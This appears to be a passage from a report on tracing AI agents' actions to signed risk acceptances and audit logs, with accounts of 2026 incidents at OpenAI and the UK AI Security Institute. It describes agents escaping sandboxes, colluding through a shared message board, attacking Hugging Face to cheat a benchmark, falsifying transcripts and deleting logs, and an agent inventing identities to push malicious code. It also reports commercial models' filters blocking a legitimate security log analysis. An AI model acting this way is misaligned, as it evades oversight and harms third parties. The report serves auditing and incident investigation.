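Writing this table helps the person drafting the acceptance find conditions that can't be checked against the logs. For example, no log field corresponds to "the agent uses customer data responsibly", so the drafter has to replace that condition with something measurable or move it to the list of unknowns.

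It is safer to have a program outside the model look up the acceptance before each action than to have an engineer put its identifier, "RA-07", in a settings file. The settings file is easier, but the logging software then copies the identifier into every record, including records from after 30 August. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a controller outside the model that does this kind of check, using the example of an agent that has approved a $4,800 claim under a rule that lets it approve anything below $5,000 without senior review. Before the payment goes out, the controller rebuilds the case from its event log, then checks the approval, the agent's authority, the evidence, the policy version and whether anyone could reverse the payment. It stores the outcome with every input it used and its position in the log.

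The design separates an approval, a recorded decision, from an allowance, permission to proceed with the case as it now stands. If the policy changes on Wednesday, an approval from Monday may not lead to an allowance on Friday. RA-07 works like an approval. The identifier in each email's audit record should come from an allowance, so that its presence means a program found the acceptance valid for that email at that moment.

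### Finding actions that no valid acceptance covers

The first check starts from actions. The shop could run it before each email and block any that fail, or run it every night on the day's log.

1. List every consequential action in a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the mail gateway's, and find the matching audit record. If there is none, report the action as unlogged.
2. Read the acceptance identifier and fetch that version of the acceptance. If either is missing, report the action as having no acceptance.
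3. Confirm that the signatory had authority and that the action came after signing and before expiry or withdrawal. If not, report the acceptance as not in force.
4. Compare the configuration, tools, data and volume with the scope, and the state of each control with the acceptance. Report any mismatch.
5. If a field that steps 3 and 4 rely on is blank, report "cannot tell". If nothing has failed, mark the action as covered.

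The check starts from the gateway because the agent's log may be missing some emails. In an experiment cited by Zhao, Dai and colleagues deleted or invented 28 entries in the log that an agent's own software keeps. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, but a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

Step 5 follows *Auditable Agents* (2026), where a missing field leaves a policy check undecidable. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) is stricter. In its design, an unknown result at a mandatory check blocks the action, and a missing record is an operational failure rather than a gap to fill in later. The better approach depends on when the check runs. Blocking a delivery email before it is sent does little harm, because the email can wait an hour while somebody finds out whether the filter is on. Once the email has gone, "cannot tell" is the accurate answer, because reporting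 a violation would be a guess.

### Finding conditions that failed or that nobody tested

The second check starts from acceptances.

1. List every acceptance in force during the period, and any expired one whose identifier still appears in the log.
2. For each condition, look up the log field, the threshold and how often a result is due.
3. If a result breaches the threshold, report the condition as broken and list the actions that went ahead without it.
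4. If the condition names no field, or a result that was due is missing, report it as never tested for that interval.
5. Report a condition as held only if the results cover every interval, or every action where the condition applies to each one.
6. Send the broken and untested conditions to the signatory, and suspend the agent if the acceptance requires it.

The untested conditions are easy to overlook because nothing in the log looks wrong. If staff skip the weekly sample throughout July, the log contains no bad results for July.

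Reporting "held" takes much more evidence than reporting "broken". One email sent with the filter off breaks the first condition, whatever else is in the log. To show that the condition held, the shop has to account for every email. Zhao proves that no rule can safely answer "held" from the agent's log alone, because an unlogged email sent with the filter off would leave that log unchanged. The gateway's record would show the extra email.

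Zhao's method gives one of three verdicts on a claim about an agent: supported, contradicted or undecidable. These correspond closely to held, broken and never tested. He hasn't tested the method, but suggests doing so by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the records, and counting how often the verdicts are wrong. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) similarly degrades records of decisions in a controlled way and measures how often people or programs would claim more than the remaining evidence supports.

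### What 90 days of emails can show

The delivery agent sends 500 emails a week. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the expected number of harmful emails is about 2.6 a year. In week six, a large marketplace starts listing the shop's goods, and the volume rises to 20,000 emails a week. Each email is as risky as before, but the expected number of harmful ones rises to 104 a year.

If the acceptance had stated only the rate, it would still look valid. Because it also limits the volume, the first check reports every email after the 600th that week. If the agent sends emails evenly, it sends the 600th about five hours into the week. The second check reports that the volume condition is broken. The head of customer service then has to decide whether 104 leaked addresses a year are tolerable, which the acceptance she signed in June doesn't cover.

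Live use can't confirm the original rate within 90 days either. By the same calculation as for the refund agent, 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 independent emails with no harm, which would take 60 weeks at the original volume. The 90 days supply only about 6,500 emails, and even if all of them are harmless, they support only a rate below about 1 in 2,200. An agent with twice the accepted rate would still have about a 27% chance of going 90 days without a harmful email.

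Someone can still sign the acceptance, but it should give 1 in 10,000 as an estimate from tests and 1 in 2,200 as the lowest rate that live use could support by the expiry date. At 1 in 2,200, the agent would send about 12 harmful emails a year. Signing for 90 days is reasonable if the shop could tolerate that many, but if 12 would be a disaster, the shop needs more testing before launch or a better filter.

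At 20,000 emails a week, the agent would send 30,000 in a week and a half. The shop would get its evidence much sooner, but if the estimate is right, about three customers' addresses would leak in that time.

All of this assumes that somebody would notice a harmful email. Customers who receive a stranger's address may just delete the message. If the shop relies on staff checking 50 emails a week, they will have checked only 650 after 90 days, which is enough to support a rate of harmful emails below about 1 in 220. The formula should use the number of emails somebody checked, which can be far smaller than the number the agent sent.

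The choice of trigger for review also involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed problems. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, there is a 48% chance of at least one harmful email in the 90 days, a 14% chance of at least two and a 3% chance of at least three. If the true rate is 1 in 2,200, the chance of at least two is 79%, and of at least three, 57%. A trigger at the second harmful email therefore gives fairly few false alarms and would probably detect a rate four or five times too high. The shop should still investigate the first one, because a customer's address has leaked even if the overall rate is acceptable.

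### Approvals and waivers in the same log

Ojewale and colleagues define three kinds of decision event for their shared log: approvals, risk waivers and attestations. A risk waiver permits a departure from a standard control for a limited time or scope. An attestation is a statement about, for example, licensing or the completeness of an evaluation. Each event records who owns the decision, the reasons for it, the systems it applies to, any constraints, and supporting documents such as a risk assessment.

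Decisions and technical events share identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. A reviewer who filters the log by deployment sees the approval, the change of settings and the later incident in order. If an engineer turned off the address filter on 10 July, the reviewer would expect a risk waiver just before it and would notice if there were none. Ojewale and colleagues also suggest stricter profiles for particular sectors, which could, for example, require approval before any deployment.

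In this design, RA-07 would be an approval event. The hazard and the residual risk would have to go into a free-form field, and the design doesn't specify which log field to use to test each constraint. An individual email would be linked to RA-07 through the deployment identifier, so a reviewer would have to work out from the dates which acceptance applied.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library to show that the design is feasible. It records events from model training and from a web service, and has a command-line tool for entering approvals and waivers. They applied the design to two hypothetical cases, the bank's mortgage assistant and an assistant that drafts clinical notes. They didn't test it on an agent that uses tools, or with real auditors. They also point out that a log records the order of events, not their causes. An address that leaked on 11 July may have leaked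 because the filter was off, or the filter might have missed it anyway.

### A signature over the decision and its evidence

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, deals with an agent that has stopped and can't safely restart by itself. A person has to let it resume, refuse, or change its approved baseline. The result is an "accountability proof block" with three parts:

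- **System evidence:** fingerprints of the approved baseline and of the log up to that moment, a measure of how far the agent's behaviour has drifted, the time, the cause of the halt and a unique identifier.
- **Human decision:** who decided, what they decided, why, and within what scope.
- **Signature:** a digital signature that covers both of the other parts.

The signature covers both the decision and the evidence, so attaching the decision to a different log would invalidate the signature. For RA-07, a signature over the acceptance and the two test reports would likewise stop matching if somebody later improved the figures in T-31.

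Fernandez tested the design with simulated agents, which halted 3,812 times. The system recovered by itself 2,012 times and produced a signed block for the other 1,800. He then made 1,800 attempts to alter, forge or replay signed blocks, and the checking software detected all of them. This is strong evidence that the software works as designed, though the result is largely what one would expect from the mathematics of signatures.

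The simulation provides much less evidence about the human part, because every decision came from a preset policy. Under the default policy, all 1,800 decisions were "resume". A second policy, run on the same halts, resumed 1,037 times, refused 727 times and changed the baseline 36 times. Every block was validly signed under both policies, so a valid signature does not show how cautious a decision was.

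Fernandez says the block proves which key signed but not whether its owner had the authority to sign. The scope is also free text in the current version, so a program can't compare an action with it. A company could fix both problems by adding a list of roles and a fixed vocabulary for scopes.

### A standard file format for accepted risks

OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, is NIST's set of machine-readable formats for security documents. One format covers the plan of action and milestones, the list of known weaknesses that a US authorising official reads before approving a system. NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer* explains that this format stores a risk acceptance in the entry for the risk, as one kind of "deviation" alongside false positives and adjusted risk ratings. Every plan of action and milestones must refer to a specific system, by either its security plan or a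 unique identifier.

OSCAL keeps a risk and its acceptance in the same entry, whereas somebody who updates a risk can forget to update an acceptance kept in a separate PDF. A program can also list every accepted risk in a system from its OSCAL entries. The format has fields for responsible parties and dated approvals, and NIST's field reference explains how a link can point to a resource that includes a hash. The shop could therefore link RA-07 to a month's log and later show that the log hadn't changed.

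In *Continuous Proactive Security with OSCAL*, Iorga (2025) shows that observations hold the evidence and the affected assets, while risks have a description and a status. According to NIST, an assessor's findings lead to risks, and the system's owner tracks the remaining ones until someone closes them. This suits a weakness that somebody will eventually fix, but the delivery agent's residual risk will exist for as long as the agent runs, so its entry needs an expiry date more than a closing date.

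OSCAL is the only one of these designs with evidence of commercial adoption. NIST based the format on the requirements of FedRAMP, the US programme for authorising cloud services, and ServiceNow, a business software company, sells a tool that imports and exports these plans. The tool shows that companies can exchange the files, but not that the files help anyone trace an agent's action, because the format describes systems and their weaknesses, while individual tool calls are recorded in other logs.

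### Safety cases that change with operating data

An ordinary safety case is an argument about a system as its engineers expect it to run. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits Denney, Pai and Habli with the idea of a "dynamic" safety case, which engineers update throughout a system's life. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires indicators that show when a claim in the safety case may be false.

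*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) links safety indicators to the controls or claims they test, using the example of an aircraft that steers itself along the runway with a neural network. Each indicator consists of a metric, a threshold and an amount of exposure, such as "at most two failures in ten taxi runs". One control switches off the neural network when it can't see the runway markings properly. This control works in 24 of 32 tests (75%), then fails in four of the next ten real runs, which lowers its combined success rate to 30 in 42, or about 71%.

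They then feed the new figure into the risk estimate, along with a higher estimate of how often something hides the markings. The chance of the aircraft leaving the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, but the risk category stays at "low", so someone reading only the category would see no change. If the operators also let the emergency brakes engage later, the chance rises to about 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the approved level, possibly before any aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai use the term "practical drift" for this pattern, in which people loosen controls a little at a time and the lack of accidents hides the rising risk.

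The same method works for the delivery agent. The filter caught 48 of 50 planted errors before launch. If it catches only seven of ten in the June test, the combined result is 55 of 60, which means it misses about 1 in 12 wrong addresses instead of 1 in 25. If the agent still gets 1 address in 400 wrong, the estimated rate of harmful emails rises to 1 in 4,800. That is above the accepted rate, so it triggers a review after one month, without waiting for 30,000 emails or a leaked address. The calculation assumes that planted errors resemble real ones. If staff followed the data protection officer's advice and planted addresses from the same block of flats, the ten may have been unusually hard to catch and the original 50 unusually easy.

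The aircraft figures are illustrative, and Denney and Pai's tool, which shows the indicators next to the claims they support, is only a prototype. For AI systems, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) identified a need for further research on when and how to update a safety case after deployment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a pattern with the same elements: indicators linked to claims, alert thresholds, logs of release approvals, and automatic links to earlier versions.

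| Design | What it records about the decision | Link to the agent's log | What it has run on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ojewale and colleagues | Owner, reasons, scope, constraints | Same log, with a shared deployment identifier | A small Python library; two hypothetical cases on paper |
| Fernandez | Person, decision, reasons, scope, signature | Fingerprint of the log up to the decision | Simulated halts and tampering, with preset decisions |
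| OSCAL | Acceptance inside the risk's entry, with responsible parties | Optional links, which can carry a hash | Commercial software for security plans |
| Denney and Pai | Approved level of risk | Indicators that re-estimate the risk from operating data | An invented aircraft example; a prototype tool |

None of the four requires each action to carry the identifier of the acceptance it ran under, so a company would have to add that itself. Otherwise they combine well. A small company would probably benefit most from a shared log and a few indicators. Signatures become more important when the signatory might later deny signing, and OSCAL becomes more important when a customer or regulator wants the file.

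### Why links go out of date

Agents change often, and every change can leave the acceptance referring to something that no longer exists. Azarang's content-addressed identifiers show when this happens but don't determine which changes should matter. Under Zabolotnii's rule, an approval is void if the context, the rules, the component, the input or the output changes before the action. That is sensible for approving one medication order, but it would void RA-07 at every email, because every email has a new input.

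A 90-day acceptance therefore has to state which changes it allows and which void it. The shop might allow edits to the email's greeting if the new version passes T-30 and T-31, with the new fingerprint added to the scope automatically. A new model or a new tool would need a new signature. If the list of permitted changes is too short, the head of customer service will have to sign every week and will soon stop reading the acceptances before signing them.

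Identifiers can also go out of date. NIST requires an OSCAL file to get a new identifier at every edit, even for a spelling correction, whereas the identifiers of items inside the file are not for tracking versions. The audit record needs the file's identifier to show which wording was in force, and the item's identifier so that corrections don't seem to break the link.

Before changing a control, the shop will want to know how the change would affect the residual risk, and its log may not contain enough detail to show this. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) replayed logged runs of an agent under proposed new rules. One rule stopped the agent when a monitor gave an action a high risk score. If the log recorded that harm had occurred in a run but not at which step, nobody could tell whether the stop would have come in time, and the highest rate of harm they had to allow for rose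 by up to 2.5 times. They also tested two rules that refuse an action and let the agent try again. A log of 7,200 runs wasn't enough to determine whether either rule was acceptable, because it had no examples of what the agent does after a refusal. Rerunning only the blocked cases from saved states settled the question for both rules. These tests took place in a sandbox, but they suggest that the shop should log the time of each harmful step, and save the agent's state at that point, before it needs to revise an acceptance.

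### Whether an identifier means anything

A company under pressure to show traceability could stamp "RA-07" on every record and produce a log in which every action is linked to an acceptance. The first check would catch the crudest cases because it compares each action with the acceptance's scope, dates and controls, but it wouldn't catch a scope so broad that every action fits. An acceptance for "all customer service tasks, at any volume" would pass the check every night, but readers would learn almost nothing from it.

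Occasional failures are one sign that the link between an acceptance and the audit records is meaningful. If the checks have run for a year without reporting a problem, the shop should test them by expiring an acceptance or turning off the filter in a test environment to see whether a report arrives. It can also ask someone who didn't write the acceptance to look at ten random emails and say, from the record alone, what would have made each one unacceptable.

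### Hazards that nobody foresaw

Like the medical device file, an acceptance can't cover a hazard that nobody identified. Zabolotnii tested mandatory checks on a coding agent's proposed file changes, first with cases he wrote himself and then with 124 cases that a model from another company wrote blind. Of those 124, 79 contained a planted fault, and the checks let 35 of the faulty cases through. A rule based on an overall risk score let the same number through, even with the best possible settings. The checks had no detector for those faults, so no way of combining their results could have caught them.

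The delivery agent could have the same problem. Suppose it puts the product's name in the subject line, and a family that shares an inbox learns that one of them has ordered a pregnancy test. Both checks pass because the address is right, the filter is on, the volume is normal and RA-07 is in force. The email is still harmful. The shop accepted a risk about addresses, but nobody has considered the risk that a subject line reveals what a customer ordered.

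Links can still make such a hazard easier to deal with once someone reports it. The shop can trace a complaint about one email to its configuration, and from there find every other email with a product name in the subject line. It can then add the hazard to the log, decide whether to accept it, and record that the earlier emails went out under an acceptance that didn't cover it. This works only if complaints include the email's identifier and someone treats a complaint that matches no logged hazard as a reason to add one.

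A narrow scope also gives some protection before anyone complains. If the delivery agent starts reading customers' medical notes, step 4 of the first check reports it even though nobody predicted what could go wrong. The pregnancy test email is harder to detect because the agent used only the tools and data it was meant to use. Finding it before a complaint would require a person to read the emails without looking for a particular hazard.

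## How much of what agents did can be reconstructed from their records?

Tracing an action to a risk acceptance requires a usable record of the action. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and several teams then tried to reconstruct the agents' actions from the records. These reconstructions are a hard test of audit trails because many agents were involved and some tampered with their own logs.

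OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can find and exploit software flaws. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents discovered that they could leave one another messages in Artifactory, the internal service that supplied their software packages, and about 1,200 did so between 8 and 13 July. Agents also reached the open internet through Artifactory, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently hoping to learn how to cheat on the benchmark. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

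OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives an unusually full account of its evidence, including the gaps.

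### What the investigators had to work with

The main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results in order. Many were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. The researchers also had a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries.

Of those entries, 87% were fragments of about 5,900 files, which agents sent by cutting them into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Only about 63,000 entries were ordinary messages, so a count of raw entries would have overstated the amount of conversation nearly twentyfold. Wijk and colleagues decoded 4,489 of the files but inspected far fewer. They also had to separate the board from a storage area of about 20 million entries, which they could do because the agents consistently started their messages with the same two letters.

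OpenAI supplied the transcripts in stages, over three visits of two days each.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the researchers learned about their evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | They couldn't tell how much was missing, and the full copy of the board arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The set held a minority of the agents' activity, which OpenAI then put at roughly 30% |
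| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The set held a bit over 90% of the activity on the board, and some of its entries were false |

For the first two visits, OpenAI picked transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as the flaws the agents exploited or the names of Hugging Face's internal systems. That kind of search finds agents whose part in the attack someone already knows how to describe, but it can easily miss an agent that only handed out tasks or built tools for others. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address and found 1,196, some of them already in the earlier set. An outsider can understand and check this rule, and it doesn't depend on a theory of what went wrong.

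The researchers originally planned a single visit. If they had stopped there, they would have reported on less than a third of the activity and could only have guessed at the rest. The online shop would make a similar mistake if it investigated its refund agent by reviewing only the conversations that led to complaints.

### Checking one record against another

Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board to measure how complete their final set of transcripts was. They had an AI analyst search all the transcripts for the action that wrote each message. The analyst found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for another six. In some of those six cases, the transcript ended before the agent sent the message or was missing the part where it did. The researchers concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity,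 and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it.

These figures are somewhat uncertain because they come from a sample of 100. With 93 successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97%. The AI analyst could also have matched a message to the wrong agent. However, OpenAI had earlier repeated the same kind of test at a larger scale on the smaller set and also found a low figure.

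The shop checks its delivery agent against the mail gateway's list in the same way, but that agent can't change the list, whereas the agents at OpenAI wrote the board themselves. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over a cluster that ran Artifactory, which would have made it fairly easy to delete messages. The researchers found that agents had tried to delete or edit messages, but found no attempt that succeeded. They think it unlikely that agents altered the copy in a way that mattered, though they can't rule it out.

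The 90% figure also covers only activity on the board. Tens of thousands of agents ran, but the search picked out only those that had touched the board, so an agent that broke the rules on its own would appear in neither source. Some agents also passed files to each other through outside services, though scans of the transcripts suggested that this was a small part of their communication.

### Lost stretches and missing times

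Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Some broke off early. Others lost recent entries when the agent's container was reset, which returned the agent to an earlier state and erased what it had done since. An agent could therefore send a message and continue after a reset with no trace of the message in its transcript or memory. The message stayed on the board, which is how the researchers noticed some of these gaps. From a separate analysis, they estimate that resets removed 3–4% of the agents' activity after the agents had found the board. A log that only adds entries would have kept both the erased activity and a record of the reset.

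The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, only an approximate start and end. OpenAI told the researchers that it couldn't reconstruct the times within the available time and computing budget, so the researchers estimated them. They looked for points where an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and spaced the entries between those points evenly in time. If an agent saw 14:00 and then 14:10, with 19 entries in between, the fifth would get the time 14:02:30.

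The method was tested by hiding a known time and predicting it from its neighbours, about 139,000 times. The median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the test mostly measures accuracy where other known times are close by. Estimates near the beginning or end of a transcript could be wrong by hours. OpenAI also looked up the correct times of 20 actions, which agreed with the known times to within seconds and with the estimates to within a few minutes.

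That is accurate enough to tell on which afternoon the attack grew, but often not which of two agents acted first when they read and answered each other within minutes. For example, three agents appear to have falsified transcript entries before the agent whose announcement made the practice spread, and the researchers can't tell whether they did or the times are wrong. A time field in every audit record would have shown the order.

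### Entries that the agents falsified

Agents had falsified tool-call entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, so those transcripts didn't match what had actually run. The agents did this because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and obvious to a reader who saw them.

The 7% is best read as a minimum, because the AI sweep that produced it missed several cases the researchers knew about from other evidence. They also looked for subtler falsification, and for agents that had falsified many entries in pursuit of some larger aim, and found neither. They argue that such tampering probably didn't happen, because they would expect to see intermediate cases between crude tests and tampering that hides itself completely. This argument is reasonable, but it can't rule out the subtler cases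 because, as the researchers acknowledge, sufficiently successful tampering might leave no trace in the transcript.

A hash chain wouldn't have exposed these entries because they were false when written. Keeping the log away from the agents does seem to have protected existing entries fairly well. Many agents edited or deleted log files inside their own containers, but this didn't affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by a different mechanism. The researchers found no agent that had managed to change an earlier entry in its real transcript by 13 July.

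The researchers found the falsified entries only on the third visit. A check for deception in the earlier, smaller set had not found them, so a reader of the early August draft would have had no reason to doubt any entry.

### AI analysts and their errors

Even at a million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would come to roughly a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 working years to read at 250 words a minute. The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. An internal research model powered the rest, and the researchers couldn't run it because OpenAI had shut it down.

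The main method was a sweep, in which GPT-5.6 Sol searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as an attempt to warn a human, and scored each relevant passage from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then studied the highest-scoring passages, along with random samples, and wrote up its conclusions. The researchers ran twelve sweeps over the full set and spot-checked the results by hand. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, and the AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. For two of the sweeps, on large joint projects and on team structures, the researchers didn't have time to read and use much of the output.

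The analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to take the side of the agent they were reading about. When an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, the analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk describes the AI analysis as "very credulous" in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express.

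The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate copies of itself. The model had cooperated with other agents in the attack, and the researchers also can't rule out that it misled them, though they noticed no specific lie. Using a model from another developer would reduce that risk, but not the carelessness.

Some of the report's findings depend much more than others on the analysts. Anyone with access to the records can recheck whether a particular agent wrote a particular message. It is much harder to recheck a summary of how hundreds of agents divided up their work, or the claim that no agent tried to alert a human, which is true only if the analysts' search missed no such attempt.

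### How well models find the faulty step

Real incidents have no answer key for checking analysts' conclusions, but researchers have built benchmarks that provide one by having people mark the errors in agents' logs first.

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, uses logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several agents work together. The goal is to find the "decisive" error, the earliest step at which replacing the agent's action with a correct one would have turned the failure into a success. This definition excludes harmless slips and later errors that followed from the first. Identifying the decisive error requires judgement, because logs don't record what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

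The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Giving the model the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while going through it step by step was better for finding the decisive step. The step matters more for the shop, because a support agent that caused a wrong refund may have misread the photo or skipped the check for an earlier refund, and each error would call for a different hazard control.

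TRAIL, also from 2025, has 148 logs in which people marked 841 errors, including failures of reasoning, planning and tool use. A model must identify each error's type and its place in the log. The best model at the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

These scores come from models that are many releases old, so they are a poor guide to what a model can do in late 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's result on the message board, where it found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages, is more recent. But that task was easier in one respect, because the analyst had the message's text and only had to find where it came from. Deciding which action was the decisive error is closer to what an investigator needs when asking which control failed.

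### The same attack in the victim's logs

Hugging Face, the target of the intrusion, reconstructed it at first without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that AI analysts went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, which also kept stolen passwords in the logs within the company. It advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

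A later and more detailed timeline, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, in about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face describes these as the actions it was "able to recover" and doesn't estimate how many it couldn't. Many came from an outside customer's sandbox, which the agents had taken over as a base for the attack. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the intrusion, then matched them with records from its own platform. Without those logs, the reconstruction would presumably have been much less complete.

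Hugging Face's records come partly from systems that logged the effects of the agents' actions, so an agent that falsified its transcript at OpenAI wouldn't have changed those records by doing so. Comparing the 17,600 actions one by one with the transcripts would test both sets of records, and might expose falsified entries that a search of the transcripts alone can't find. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from the two companies' timelines but concentrated on the agents' behaviour.

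The logs of the victim, Hugging Face, were much less useful for identifying who was responsible. When the company first disclosed the attack, it didn't know which model had powered it. Its later timeline refers to "the agent", while the transcripts at OpenAI pointed to about 700 agents.

A few shared details connected the two investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account on the outside service in its own evidence. These details served as trace links, although nobody had designed them for that purpose. If the attackers had revealed less, two companies in this position might have taken far longer to make the connection.

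### The delay before anyone looked

OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI connected them to the attack nine days later and disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July. During that time, it held many of the transcripts later used to explain the incident. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

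On 19 July, unusual activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alert that led to the discovery, but at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. Agents had been leaving each other notes in Artifactory since May. Responders had traced a 27 June alert to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but they let the run continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

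When an agent damages a company's systems, how soon the company gets the record matters as much as the record's quality. Hugging Face had to identify stolen credentials and lock out the agents without the transcripts, which would have shown it where to look.

### A smaller set of runs at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

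In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff opened the agent's records within minutes, found the malicious code, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI was not monitoring the transcripts as the evaluation ran, so an agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI says it is now adding monitoring that can check transcripts during a run.

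After the alert, staff reviewed all 122 runs, combining automated scans of the transcripts with expert analysis. The number was small enough that they didn't need to choose a sample, which avoided the selection problem that held up the investigation at OpenAI. The scans could still have missed something within a run. AISI is also reviewing past evaluations for similar behaviour, which is possible only where it kept the records.

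One finding required comparing runs. An agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Someone who read only a later run would see an agent using an account but not who had created it. An identifier for each run wouldn't solve this, because the agents were connected through a public website. The first agent had also edited some of its earlier public activity to look harmless after someone challenged it, so the website alone would have been a poor record of what it did.

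Hugging Face's 17,600 actions were individual steps, many of them single commands, while AISI's 19 were distinct acts outside the limits of the test, any of which could take many steps. The two counts therefore shouldn't be compared as measures of severity. A company that sets a review trigger at "three unauthorised actions" would need to say whether it means steps or distinct acts.

### Who decided what outsiders could examine

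OpenAI set the dates of the outside investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the researchers on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The scope excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour during training, which dates from May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its response. The researchers could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems, and could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices.

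OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published report, which paraphrases the others. The researchers state that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can't verify this statement, though the researchers could have refused to make it.

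Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and is a colleague of one of the investigators, told the New York Times that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He considers the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure more revealing. In the same article, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, pointed out that outside experts get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have trade secrets. One commenter on the report's LessWrong page argued that nobody should call the work independent, because OpenAI could refuse access next time if it disliked the result.

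Wijk and colleagues partly agree with that last point. They took no payment, though they accepted the free computing. They write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and they credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and supplying more data each time they asked.

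OpenAI probably didn't dictate the published findings, since they are unflattering to the company. The limits on scope are a more serious problem, because even an honest report can't account for records the researchers never saw. On the second visit, for example, the researchers had only about 30% of the relevant activity, and they discovered the shortfall only because they could compare what they had with the message board. They had no such check for the weeks before and after the agreed dates.

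### What METR asked for and what companies have offered

METR had published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before the first visit began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the proposal would let outside researchers run the models involved to try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the researchers got transcripts and spoke with nine staff researchers, but they had six days, no access to the main model, and no mandate to ask how training had produced the behaviour.

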